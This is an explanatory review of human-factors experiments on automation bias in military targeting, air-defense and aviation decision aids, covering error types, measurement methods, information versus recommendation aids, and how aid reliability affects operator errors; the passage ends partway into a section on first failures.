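# Laboratory Experiments on Automation Bias in Military Targeting and Air-Defense Tasks

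## What is automation bias, and how do experiments measure it?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking the available evidence. Psychologists began to use the term in the 1990s in research on airline cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring and navigation. It is also a concern in military work, where a person may have seconds to decide whether a radar track is hostile, which weapon to assign to it, or whether to fire. Armed forces often give that person a decision aid, an automated system that filters, labels, ranks or recommends while a human makes the final choice. In experiments, researchers have students, civilians or service members do a simplified version of the job, program the aid to be wrong sometimes, and count how often participants go along with it.

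The psychologist Linda Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies, divided the mistakes that result from automation bias into two kinds. An omission error is a failure to notice or act on something because the aid gave no alert. For example, an air-defense aid highlights the tracks that its software rates as threats but leaves a fast, descending aircraft unmarked, and the operator overlooks it even though the screen shows its speed and altitude. A commission error is acting on wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. For example, the aid labels a track hostile, and the operator fires even though the same screen shows the aircraft climbing along a civil air route.

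Both definitions require that better evidence was available. An operator who follows a wrong label with no other information has made a mistake, but these experiments would not count it as automation bias. Policy writers tend to define the term more loosely. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, without specifying how much reliance is too much. Experimenters can settle that point because they control what each participant could have known. The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting or discounting advice because it comes from a machine, even when the advice is good. Experiments on AI advice about strikes have to allow for both failures.

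### What the aid does for the operator

In a 2000 paper that much later work uses as its framework, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages that follow the steps of a human decision: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage a little or a lot. Information automation covers the first two stages. It gathers, sorts or highlights data but leaves the choice open, as with a map that shows the distance from each enemy unit to each friendly one. Decision automation covers the third stage by ranking options or recommending a particular action, such as engaging enemy unit 2 with artillery unit 3. An experiment on retargeting Tomahawk cruise missiles compared these two kinds of automation.

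The 2000 paper also used a ten-level scale that Sheridan helped devise in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, at level 4 it suggests one, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. From level 7 to level 10 the computer acts by itself and informs the human less and less. Most targeting experiments use levels 2 to 5, where the human must act before a weapon fires. At level 6, an operator who does nothing has in effect agreed.

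### A typical experiment, step by step

*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) is mainly about a gene, but its simulated command task is close to the standard set-up. The 100 participants, aged 18 to 28, saw a map with three enemy units, three friendly battalions, six friendly artillery units and a headquarters. They had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and the artillery unit that should engage it. The researchers had worked out the rules with military experts: only artillery could engage, the target had to lie within 20 km, the closest pair had priority, and nearness to headquarters broke ties. Every map therefore had a correct answer, which real targeting decisions often lack.

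Participants first practised, and repeated the practice if they scored under 70%. They then did 50 trials without an aid as a baseline, 50 with an aid that was always right, and 200 with an aid that was 80% reliable. Reliability is the share of an aid's outputs that are correct, and the experimenter usually sets it in advance. In the last 200 trials, the aid recommended the right pairing on 160 and a wrong one on 40. Those 40 were failure trials, meaning trials on which the aid is wrong or is silent when it should give an alert. The researchers had told participants only that the recommendations were highly but not perfectly reliable. Participants who doubted a recommendation could click a button to see the relevant distances, but this used up some of the ten seconds.

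Accuracy averaged about 83% without the aid, 89% with the 80% reliable aid and 94% with the perfect aid, so the imperfect aid still helped overall. Within the 200 trials, participants were less accurate and slower when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

Parasuraman and colleagues recorded accuracy, decision time, how often people clicked to check, and a trust rating from 1 to 10 after each block. Many experiments also measure workload, usually with a questionnaire about effort and time pressure. Many also give participants a secondary task, such as keeping a cursor on a moving target or answering messages, but this experiment did not. A secondary task matters because participants with nothing else to do can check every recommendation, and few operators have only one task.

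Trust ratings are easy to collect, but they may not show how much people depend on an aid. Wickens, in slides published by the National Academies, distinguishes trust, an attitude that people report, from dependence, which is how much they actually use the aid, and notes that the correlation between the two is often low. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the aid is in the situation at hand. Researchers separately measure two forms of dependence on an alerting aid. Compliance is responding as the aid directs when it gives an alert, and reliance is refraining from checking or acting when it gives none.

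### Hits, misses and false alarms

The percentage of correct answers doesn't show which kind of error a person made, and that matters a great deal when the decision is whether to shoot. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s from work on radar, sorts answers into four categories. Firing on a hostile track is a hit, and failing to fire on one is a miss. Firing on a friendly track is a false alarm, and holding fire on one is a correct rejection.

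Two quantities then describe the person. Sensitivity is the ability to tell hostile tracks from friendly ones, and response bias is the readiness to call a track hostile when the evidence is unclear. Suppose two operators each judge 50 hostile and 50 friendly tracks. The first fires on 40 hostile and 10 friendly tracks, and the second fires on 45 hostile and 17 friendly tracks. Sensitivity is usually measured as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Both operators have a d′ of about 1.7, so they tell hostile from friendly about equally well. Response bias is usually measured as c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is zero for the first operator and about −0.43 for the second. A negative value means a greater readiness to fire.

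This separation is useful because an aid can change either quantity. A good aid raises sensitivity by giving the operator information. A "hostile" label that the operator accepts too readily may only lower the evidence the operator requires before firing, which produces more hits and more friendly-fire deaths.

The same four boxes apply to the aid. Setting an alarm to go off on weak evidence makes the aid false-alarm-prone, meaning that its errors are mostly alerts without a target. With a stricter setting, the aid becomes miss-prone, and its errors are mostly targets without an alert. A combat identification aid helps a shooter tell friendly forces from others, often by querying a friendly transponder. If a friendly soldier's transponder is broken, the aid gets no reply, and the shooter has to decide how much weight to give the missing reply.

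### The flight experiment of 1999

The field's foundational experiment, published by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, did not involve weapons. The trade article *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes how 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half with a computer aid and half with instruments alone. The first study in Skitka's NASA report appears to be the same experiment, and the report gives its method and numerical results in detail.

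Each student sat at a screen with four panels. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for their own aircraft, a continuous task that took most of their attention. A map showed the aircraft passing coloured waypoints, and students had to press the matching button for each one. A set of gauges occasionally drifted into a red zone, which also required a button press. In the aided group, the fourth panel displayed a message for these events with a directive on how to respond. There were 100 events over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each. The aid gave no message for six events and a wrong directive for six others.

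The experimenters told the students who had the aid that it could miss events or give faulty information, and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The students therefore knew to trust the gauges and map when the aid disagreed with them.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Six events the aid did not announce: average missed | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Six wrong directives: average followed | 3.92 (65%) | no comparison |
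| 88 events with correct prompts: average correct | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| All 100 events: average correct | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The figures that later writers quote (41% against 3% for omissions, 65% for commissions) follow from these averages. Skitka's discussion gives the aided group 65% accuracy on the six unannounced events, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six means 59%. The 65% seems to come from the commission errors.

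The omission result is strong. Both groups faced the same six events on the same screen without prompts, and the group that had grown used to prompts missed about thirteen times as many. The commission result is weaker evidence, though the number is larger. Skitka reported no unaided rate, reasoning that nobody can follow a directive that never appears. The totals in the table add up only if the unaided students responded correctly to all six commission events. That is plausible, since someone with no aid has little reason to press a button for a gauge in its normal range, but it would have been better to report the rate.

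The aided students did better overall, by about five events in 100, because correct prompts helped far more often than the failures hurt. They estimated that the aid was about 81% reliable in announcing events and about 82% reliable in its directives, when the true figure for each was 94%. They followed most of its wrong directives anyway. Only one student in the aided group followed none, and 23% followed all six wrong directives.

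Skitka's second study tested four remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Having a second crew member made no difference to omission or commission errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each directive. Telling students that they must check every directive did not reliably help. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

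### The comparison that shows an aid caused the error

To show that an aid causes errors, an experiment has to compare performance on wrong-advice trials with unaided performance on equivalent items, not just with performance on right-advice trials.

Comparing scores under right and wrong advice can overstate automation bias, because right advice raises scores. Someone who can work out 80% of the maps in a targeting task alone, and accepts the aid's advice on the rest, scores 100% when the advice is right and 80% when it is wrong. That 20-point gap looks like serious bias, but without the aid the same person would have scored 80% plus a few lucky guesses, so the wrong advice did almost no harm. Parasuraman and colleagues call this gap between wrong-advice and right-advice trials the "automation bias effect." Their unaided block allows a better comparison, although it always came first, and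 people may have improved with practice.

The comparison needs equivalent items as much as it needs unaided people. Real aids tend to fail on hard cases, such as a vehicle half hidden by trees, and people fail on those too. If an experiment uses harder images in its failure trials, some of the errors would have happened without the aid. The cleanest solution is to give the same items to people who have no aid, as the flight experiment did for its six unannounced events.

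*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a medical experiment that compared correct and incorrect computer alerts with a control condition that had no alerts. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. Because the increase is measured against the control condition, it is evidence that the incorrect alerts caused harm.

An unaided condition can also help researchers tell whether a poor aid made people less accurate or just failed to help them. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 experiment, 36 people did the same task with a high-reliability aid, a low-reliability aid and no aid. They were clearly more accurate with the better aid than with the worse one, but their accuracy with the worse aid did not differ significantly from their accuracy alone. On this measure, the worse aid did not help, and there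 was no good evidence that it did harm.

### Automation bias and complacency

Complacency, a concept closely related to automation bias, is insufficient monitoring of an automated system. Complacent people detect the system's failures later or less often than they would if they did the job by hand. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for attention and the person shifts it away from the automated one, while automation bias appears when a decision aid offers a conclusion and the person gives too little attention to the underlying data. In their account, each trial on which the aid is right and the person did not check it saves effort without causing an error, so checking declines further until a noticeable failure increases it again.

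Skitka considered two explanations of commission errors. People may never seek out the contradicting information, or they may notice it but give it less weight than the computer's. Inattention can also mean looking at a gauge without taking in the reading. Error counts cannot separate these possibilities, so some experiments also record which information people open before they decide.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) tested both phenomena in a simulation of environmental process control. One group worked with an aid that performed perfectly for several trials and then gave wrong advice. For another group, the advice disappeared instead, and a control group never had an aid. Missing advice, which the researchers took as the test of complacency, made people slower and somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced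 accuracy much more. The experiment measured only the first failure after a run of perfect performance, when people had the least reason to expect one, so it probably shows both effects near their strongest.

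## Do recommendations cause more errors than organised information?

An aid can organise the evidence and leave the choice to the operator, or it can also recommend a choice. When the aid is right, a recommendation usually helps more because it leaves the operator less to do. The argument for only organising the evidence depends on the trials where the aid is wrong.

Crocoll and Coury made an early comparison in 1990 with a simulated air-defense task. Over three sessions, participants learned to recognise ten friendly and ten hostile aircraft, to pick out unknown types, and to apply two rules of engagement. The "tight" rule allowed them to fire only on hostile aircraft, and the "free" rule also allowed them to fire on unknown ones. For a fourth session, Crocoll and Coury divided them into four groups. One group worked without an aid, one saw the aircraft's status (its identity), one saw a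 recommendation, and one saw both. The aid was right on 192 of the 200 trials.

Every group made the correct decision more than 96% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups, and the aided groups were faster. The type of aid mattered on the eight failure trials. Participants who saw only the status were right on 95% of them (an average of 0.4 errors), compared with 86% for participants who saw both the status and a recommendation and 80% for participants who saw only a recommendation (1.6 errors). The unaided group's overall accuracy roughly indicates how people would have done on those trials without help. By that standard, wrong status information did almost no harm, and wrong recommendations lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points. Because only 4% of the trials were failures, this lowered accuracy over the whole session by only about 0.6 points.

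Crocoll and Coury's participants who had only a recommendation rejected about four in five of the wrong ones, so the researchers' suspicion that they followed recommendations blindly is too strong. Skitka's students followed about two thirds of their wrong directives, but unlike Crocoll and Coury's participants, they had not just spent three sessions learning to judge the evidence themselves.

A wrong recommendation always pointed to the wrong action, but a wrong label could still lead to the right one. Under the free rule, for example, an operator who sees an unknown aircraft labelled "hostile" will fire, which is the correct decision. If any of the eight failures were of this kind, the status group had fewer chances to make an error, and some of the 15-point gap came from the design of the test.

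### Redirecting Tomahawk missiles

The US Navy faced the same choice between types of aid when it was designing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. The Navy expected that a single strike could involve up to 128 missiles. If a new target appeared, such as a surface-to-air missile launcher that had just begun transmitting, the controller would have to decide which missile to divert. Software could easily list the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead. Choosing the best of them was harder to automate because it might depend on information the software did not take into account, such as an intelligence report that a second target was about to appear.

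Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether the software should rank the candidate missiles as well as list them. They trained 70 University of Virginia undergraduates from a class on human-machine interfaces for about an hour and a half, then excluded six who did badly on a quiz about reading the display, which left 64. Each student did two trials about five minutes apart. Students heard a briefing on the scenario, looked at a projected map of missiles and targets, and worked from a printed matrix with a row for each missile and a column for each target. The new target's column was red, and its cells showed how much time remained to decide for each missile that could be diverted to it. Students circled their choice while a classmate timed them with a stopwatch.

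On one of the two trials, the matrix also had a small circle beside each candidate missile, shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. The algorithm that shaded the circles used time to impact, the priorities of the missile and its original target, and how long the missile could loiter. For half of the students the ranking was wrong, because they had intelligence information that the algorithm could not use. Cummings and Guerlain varied the order of the aided and unaided trials across students.

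The matrix without icons was itself an information aid, because it left out missiles that could not reach the target and showed the time left for the others. The experiment therefore compared organised information with and without a ranking.

Students decided much faster with the ranking (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001, partial η² ≈ .37, a large effect). They were as quick when the ranking was wrong as when it was right. If they had noticed a conflict and stopped to think about it, wrong rankings should have slowed them down.

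The accuracy results are harder to interpret. Cummings and Guerlain compared aided with unaided answers using McNemar's test, which suits this comparison because each student did one trial of each kind and was either right or wrong. The test compares how many students were right only with the aid and how many were right only without it. The difference was not significant (p = .222). But half of the aided students had good advice and half had bad advice. If good advice raised accuracy and bad advice lowered it, the two effects would tend to cancel, so the result does not show that the aid had no effect on accuracy.

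They also reported that students were less accurate when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = .024), again using McNemar's test. That test requires paired data, but each student had only one aided trial, with either a right ranking or a wrong one. A test for two separate groups of 32 students, such as Fisher's exact test, would have been the normal choice. The errors went in the expected direction, but the p-value is not a reliable guide to the strength of the evidence.

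Isolating automation bias would have required comparing wrong advice with no advice. Cummings and Guerlain had the data for this, because the 32 students who received a wrong ranking had each also done a trial without icons, and McNemar's test would have suited those pairs well. They did not report the comparison. Even if they had, a higher error rate with wrong advice would have been hard to attribute to the icons, because the intelligence information probably made the problem harder in itself. Students had to combine it with the matrix, and some might have chosen the wrong missile without any icons.

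Cummings and Guerlain acknowledged that their accuracy tests did not establish cause and effect, but took the results as a reason for caution. In the next, more realistic prototype, they kept level 7 automation for finding candidate missiles, so the software did this by itself and informed the controller. They set the choice between candidates at level 1, with no recommendation, and planned to reconsider a ranking after watching how people used the prototype. They gave up a large, well-supported gain in speed to avoid a risk for which they had only weak evidence. That seems reasonable for a weapon nobody had yet operated, but the experiment does not prove that the ranking caused errors. Cummings also discussed the experiment in a 2004 paper on automation bias in time-critical decision aids.

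An aviation experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in 2001 included the comparison that the Tomahawk experiment lacked. Pilots in a simulator dealt with ice building up on the aircraft, using a status display that showed the icing condition, a display that recommended an action, or neither. Accurate recommendations led to better performance than no aid, but wrong ones led to worse performance than either no aid or the status display. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that designers should prefer status displays unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

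### The sensor-to-shooter experiments

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) made the most systematic comparison using a military task. Their 18 participants did a "sensor-to-shooter" simulation, named after the chain of steps from detecting a target to firing on it. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes the set-up. The map and task resembled those in the 2012 gene experiment. Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. They made this choice in one window on the screen and used another for communications. Trials lasted about ten seconds.

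The information aid listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units with relevant facts, such as the distances between them, and participants had to work out which pairing was best. The decision aid came in three forms. The lowest level listed every possible pairing in order of priority, the middle level showed the top three, and the highest level showed only the top one. Each aid was correct either 80% or 60% of the time.

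When the aid was right, it made participants more accurate. Decision automation helped more than information automation, and it helped most when it showed a single best choice. It also shortened decision times significantly, which is the main reason armed forces want such aids. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three forms of decision automation but not with information automation. In an earlier report on the task, from 2002, the same three researchers found that participants were less accurate with wrong recommendations than with no aid.

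From these results, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, and a moderate level for decisions unless designers can guarantee perfect reliability. The results support the advice on information better than the advice on decisions. Wrong advice hurt accuracy even at the lowest level of decision automation, where participants could see every option and the aid only ranked them. Whether the aid ranked the options mattered more than how many it listed. This evidence supports Cummings and Guerlain's decision to remove the ranking more directly than it supports a moderate level of decision automation.

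Some fielded systems automate more than the advice recommends. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo mention THAAD, the US system for intercepting ballistic missiles, which has relatively high automation for gathering information, analysing it and selecting a decision. Automation is low only for carrying out the action, which a human controls. THAAD operators are therefore closer to the participants who received recommendations than to those who received a list of distances.

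McGarry, Rovira and Parasuraman (2003) tested whether these results depended on the short sessions typical of laboratory experiments by running the battlefield task for either 10 or 30 minutes. Wrong aiding reduced accuracy more with decision automation than with information automation at both durations. It also slowed responses more with decision automation, but only in the longer session. Participants reported more stress in the longer sessions with automation. The difference between the two kinds of aid did not fade within 30 minutes, though a watch in an operations room lasts much longer.

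### Why the difference depended on reliability

In the 2007 experiment, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did, and the difference was larger when the aid was 80% reliable than when it was 60% reliable. The more reliable aid also reduced accuracy more on the trials where it was wrong.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo's explanation is that people check an aid less when it is more reliable. At 80% reliability, one recommendation in five is wrong, so accepting the advice without checking usually works. At 60%, two in five are wrong, and participants soon learn that they have to look at the map. An information aid does not offer this shortcut at either level, because participants still have to compare the pairings before choosing one.

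An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an operator either works out a problem, and gets it right 85% of the time, or accepts the aid's recommendation. With the 80% reliable aid, the operator works out half of the problems, so accuracy on failure trials is half of 85%, or about 43%. With the 60% reliable aid, the operator works out nine problems in ten, and accuracy on failure trials is about 77%. An operator who has only organised information works out every problem and scores 85% in both cases, assuming that errors in the information do not mislead them. Recommendations therefore lower accuracy on failure trials by about 42 points with the better aid and 8 points with the worse one.

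The difference was probably smaller at 60% because participants depended less on the recommendations, in which case the aid did less harm but also helped less. The smaller difference is therefore not a reason to prefer unreliable recommendations.

Raising a decision aid's reliability from 60% to 80% makes its failures rarer, but the operator becomes less likely to catch each one. Whether the operator and the aid perform better together depends on which effect is larger, and on how much worse a wrong engagement is than a slow one.

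### What a recommendation lets the operator skip

Cummings and Guerlain describe the process with a "decision ladder", a diagram that the engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced in the 1970s. It shows the steps between noticing a problem and acting on it, and what the person knows after each step. A Tomahawk controller learns of the new target, observes how the missiles and targets relate to each other, identifies candidate missiles, evaluates them, predicts the consequences of diverting each one, and compares those consequences with the goal of the strike. The controller then chooses a missile and sends the commands.

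The ladder also allows for shortcuts. An expert may skip steps in a familiar situation, and a superior's order to use a particular missile makes the evaluation unnecessary. A recommendation creates a similar shortcut, from learning of the target almost straight to choosing a missile. The software has done some version of the skipped steps, but only with the data it has. Cummings and Guerlain give the example of a missile whose communications are deteriorating. A controller could take this into account when evaluating the candidates, but may never think about it when accepting the top-ranked missile.

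An aid that lists options causes less trouble than one that ranks them because the controller still has to evaluate the options and may notice contrary evidence while doing so. When the software lists the candidate missiles, the controller skips a tedious search through fuel and warhead data and loses little by it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo similarly note that the information aid in the battlefield task did not put a value on each course of action, so participants kept doing that themselves. They add that people who receive recommendations may stop looking for options that the aid did not offer.

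People can skip a step even when they have seen the evidence. The students in the Tomahawk experiment had the intelligence information that made the ranking wrong, but the icons let them skip combining it with the matrix. Putting missing evidence on the screen will therefore not necessarily help people who discount it or look at it without taking it in.

The mechanism also predicts an exception. If the important step in a task is examining the raw evidence, an aid that tells people where to look could cause as many errors as a recommendation, because it would let them skip that step.

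### When wrong information does more damage

Galster, Parasuraman and colleagues found similar results in three visual search experiments, published in 2001 and 2002. Participants had 2.5 seconds to search a display and report whether it contained a target among distractors. On some trials an automated cue helped them. The researchers compared an information cue, which supported the search itself, with a decision cue modelled on the one in Crocoll and Coury's experiment.

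The first experiment used only the information cue, with 10 or 20 distractors. Wrong cues reduced accuracy significantly, but only with 20 distractors. Participants who answered correctly despite a wrong cue took longer, and more trials ran out of time. People could apparently recover from a wrong cue by searching the whole display only when there were few distractors.

The second experiment added the decision cue and a harder condition with 30 distractors. Both cues raised accuracy above the unaided level when they were right and lowered it below that level when they were wrong. The drop in accuracy from right cues to wrong cues was larger for the information cue than for the decision cue, the reverse of the result in the air-defense, icing and battlefield experiments.

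The third experiment gave different groups of participants cues that were 50%, 70% or 90% reliable. At all three levels, participants were more accurate with the information cue than without any aid. The decision cue improved accuracy only at 90%, made almost no difference at 70%, and reduced accuracy at 50%.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The second experiment compared trials where the cue was right with trials where it was wrong, while the results of the third appear to cover each group's performance across both kinds of trial. An information cue can cause a large drop when it is wrong and still help on average if it helps enough when it is right. That seems to have happened here, although it is odd that an information cue that was right only half the time still helped. Perhaps participants could quickly see that the cued item was not the target and still had time to look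 elsewhere.

Galster and Parasuraman attributed the reversal to the type of task. Visual search is mostly perception, because the decision takes almost no effort once the person finds the target. The icing and battlefield tasks lasted longer and required people to weigh several options after they had the facts. On this account, an aid's errors do the most harm at the stage that takes the person the most work. This fits the idea of skipped steps, because people most want to skip laborious steps.

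The distinction matters for military work because targeting includes both kinds of task. An analyst who searches drone video for a vehicle is doing visual search, and a box that software draws around part of the image counts as information automation. The advice to prefer organised information over recommendations may not protect that analyst. It applies better to an officer who must decide which weapon to use against each identified target.

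### Attempts to repair recommendations

Because correct recommendations save time, researchers have also looked for ways to keep them and reduce the harm when they are wrong. Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014) tested one approach in *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*. In the experiment, 17 participants redirected intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance assets, such as aircraft that collect images, when their tasks changed. They replanned the routes by hand, with a decision aid, or with a decision aid that also displayed contextual information, meaning the state of the factors that affect how reliable a recommendation is. This could be, for example, the age of the position report the software used to work out a route. Both aids were 80% reliable, and participants worked under low and high task demand.

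When the aid was right, participants observed more of what they had to than they did by hand. When it was wrong, performance suffered, but the contextual information reduced some of the loss. The size of the loss also depended on how demanding the task was. Accuracy varied little under low demand. Under high demand, correct advice improved it, and imperfect automation did not push it below the unaided level. So wrong advice in this task seems to have removed a benefit without doing further harm, which leaves less for the contextual display to repair than in the battlefield task. The result is promising, but with 17 participants it is weak evidence of how much of the loss such a display would recover elsewhere.

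The contextual display gives the operator a reason to doubt a particular recommendation, so the operator can save the effort of checking for the cases that need it. A second message from the same aid helps less, because it gives little reason to doubt the first. In Crocoll and Coury's experiment, people who saw both a status and a recommendation averaged only half an error fewer on failure trials than people who saw a recommendation alone.

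Contextual information may help less in route planning. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman used the dispatch of long-range delivery trucks as a civilian stand-in for military path planning, in which analysts trade off available assets, distance and the priority of each target. Participants did a quality-control check on four scenarios, so their job was closer to reviewing a plan than making one. A later paper, *Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* (2024), covers planning routes for collecting intelligence, where distances and timing restrictions make some problems much harder than others. In the battlefield task, participants could check a recommendation by comparing a few distances. Checking a route properly may mean working out the alternatives, which is most of the work the aid was supposed to save. If so, contextual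 information would help an operator see when to doubt a recommended route, but not which route to choose instead.

A newer approach is to make recommendations more transparent by showing more of the reasoning behind them. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants first learned to do the task by hand and completed 20 practice trials without automation. They then learned to use a recommender with either medium or high transparency and completed 120 trials with it. Those who accepted correct advice more often also tended to reject wrong advice more often. If participants had differed mainly in how willing they were to agree with the recommender, those who accepted more correct advice should have accepted more wrong advice too. The correlation combined participants from all conditions, so part of it may reflect differences in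 the advice they received. But it suggests that people who understood the task used the recommendations better, which is a reason to train operators to do the job by hand before giving them the aid.

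## How does an aid's reliability change the errors people make?

A more reliable aid makes fewer errors, but Rovira's battlefield experiment found that operators are less likely to notice the errors it does make. The experiment tested only two levels of reliability, too few to show how reliable an aid must be to be worth having. It also did not test how people respond when an aid that has always been right makes its first mistake.

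### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an operator correctly classifies 75% of radar tracks without help. With an aid, the operator correctly classifies 95% of tracks when the aid is right and 40% when it is wrong. If r is the aid's reliability, the operator's overall accuracy with the aid is 0.95r + 0.40(1 − r).

With an 80% reliable aid, the operator is right 84% of the time, nine percentage points better than with no aid. With a 60% reliable aid, the operator is right 73% of the time, two points worse. The aid breaks even at a reliability of about 64% (r = 0.35/0.55), where accuracy with the aid equals the unaided 75%. The break-even point depends on how accurate the operator is alone. If the operator were right 90% of the time without help, and accuracy when the aid is right and when it is wrong stayed the same, the aid would have to be about 91% reliable to break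 even.

The assumption that accuracy on failure trials stays at 40% whatever the aid's reliability is doubtful. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled 22 studies in which people used an alerting aid while doing a second task. For every 10-point rise in the share of alerts that were correct, people followed alerts without checking about 7 points more often. The equivalent increase when there was no alert was about 9 points. People checked less as the aid improved, although only a few of the studies measured checking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which people caught more of an aid's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the job by hand.

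The next table therefore lets accuracy on failure trials fall as reliability rises. These numbers are also invented.

| Aid's reliability | Accuracy when the aid is wrong | Overall accuracy | Errors on failure trials, per 100 tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 79% | 18 |
| 80% | 40% | 84% | 12 |
| 95% | 20% | 91% | 4 |
| 99% | 10% | 94% | 0.9 |

The 60% reliable aid is now better than no aid, because the operator doubts it enough to catch more of its mistakes. Overall accuracy still rises with reliability. The operator is more likely to miss each failure of a more reliable aid, but makes fewer errors on failure trials in total because failures are rarer.

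A more reliable aid fails less often, but operators can still miss more of its failures in total if they become much worse at catching them. Suppose operators miss a quarter of the failures of an 80% reliable aid, which is 5 errors per 100 tracks. If they miss 60% of the failures of a 90% reliable aid, they make 6. Going from 80% to 90% halves the number of failures, so total errors can rise only if operators become more than twice as likely to miss each one. That is possible only if they were catching more than half of the failures before.

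### Where an aid stops helping

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon used published experiments to estimate the break-even point, the reliability at which people do as well with an imperfect aid as with none. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues describe the method in *Separation Management* (2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons between an imperfect aid and no aid from 16 studies. They scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. They gave a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study tested several levels of reliability. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

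The interval makes the result look more precise than it is. Only five of the 16 studies found that an aid made performance significantly worse, so the lower end of the line rests on few data points. The scoring is also crude, because it gives 0 both to studies of aids that made no difference and to studies too small to detect a real effect.

To find out whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to air traffic controllers, Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with effect sizes instead of scores, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their break-even point was 65%, close to the original, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped. Every comparison in which an aid made people perform worse came from two studies by the same research group, and all of these comparisons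 measured performance on a secondary task. Rein and colleagues point out that the other ten studies alone would not have given a break-even point.

The studies also covered driving, baggage screening, flying and artificial search tasks. Since the break-even point depends on how well people do without help, an average over such different tasks is a poor guide to a particular air-defense console. Still, it seems that aids less than about 60% reliable often fail to help and aids more than about 80% reliable usually help. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found this pattern within a single task, where aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved detection and a 60% reliable aid did not. They also note that people tend to perform well below the best they could achieve with an aid.

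An operator who ignored a poor aid would do about as well as one who had no aid. So when an aid makes people less accurate, they must be giving its advice too much weight, or losing time and attention to it.

### More automation and worse failures

An aid can encourage people to stop checking by being reliable or by having a higher degree of automation, which means it takes over later steps of the decision or does more of the work at a given step. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. A higher degree of automation helps more when the automation works and hurts more when it fails.

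The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. In each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance and calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if they are exactly opposite. Routine performance tended to improve as automation increased (average tau 0.51). Performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the job by hand tended to get worse (−0.34), as did situation awareness, meaning how well people knew what was going on (−0.29). Subjective workload fell, but only weakly (−0.24).

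These figures show how consistently performance changed, not how much, so a significant drop of 5 points counts the same as a significant drop of 50. The results are also only loosely related to automation bias. The −0.34 is for people who had to take over after the aid failed completely and who knew it had failed. The researchers counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, along with quiz scores and other measures.

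The most quoted finding is that automation did the most harm when it went from analysing information to selecting an action. The average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90 for six experiments that crossed this boundary, but only two of them measured that performance, and both came from Manzey's group. Experiments that compared recommendations with organised information in air-defense, icing and battlefield tasks are better evidence for the boundary, because they measured what people did with wrong advice.

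### The first failure after a long run of success

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested what happens when people have only seen an aid succeed. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the students had to find its cause by clicking to open tank levels, flow readings and graphs, and then order the right repair. They also had to do two smaller tasks at the same time.

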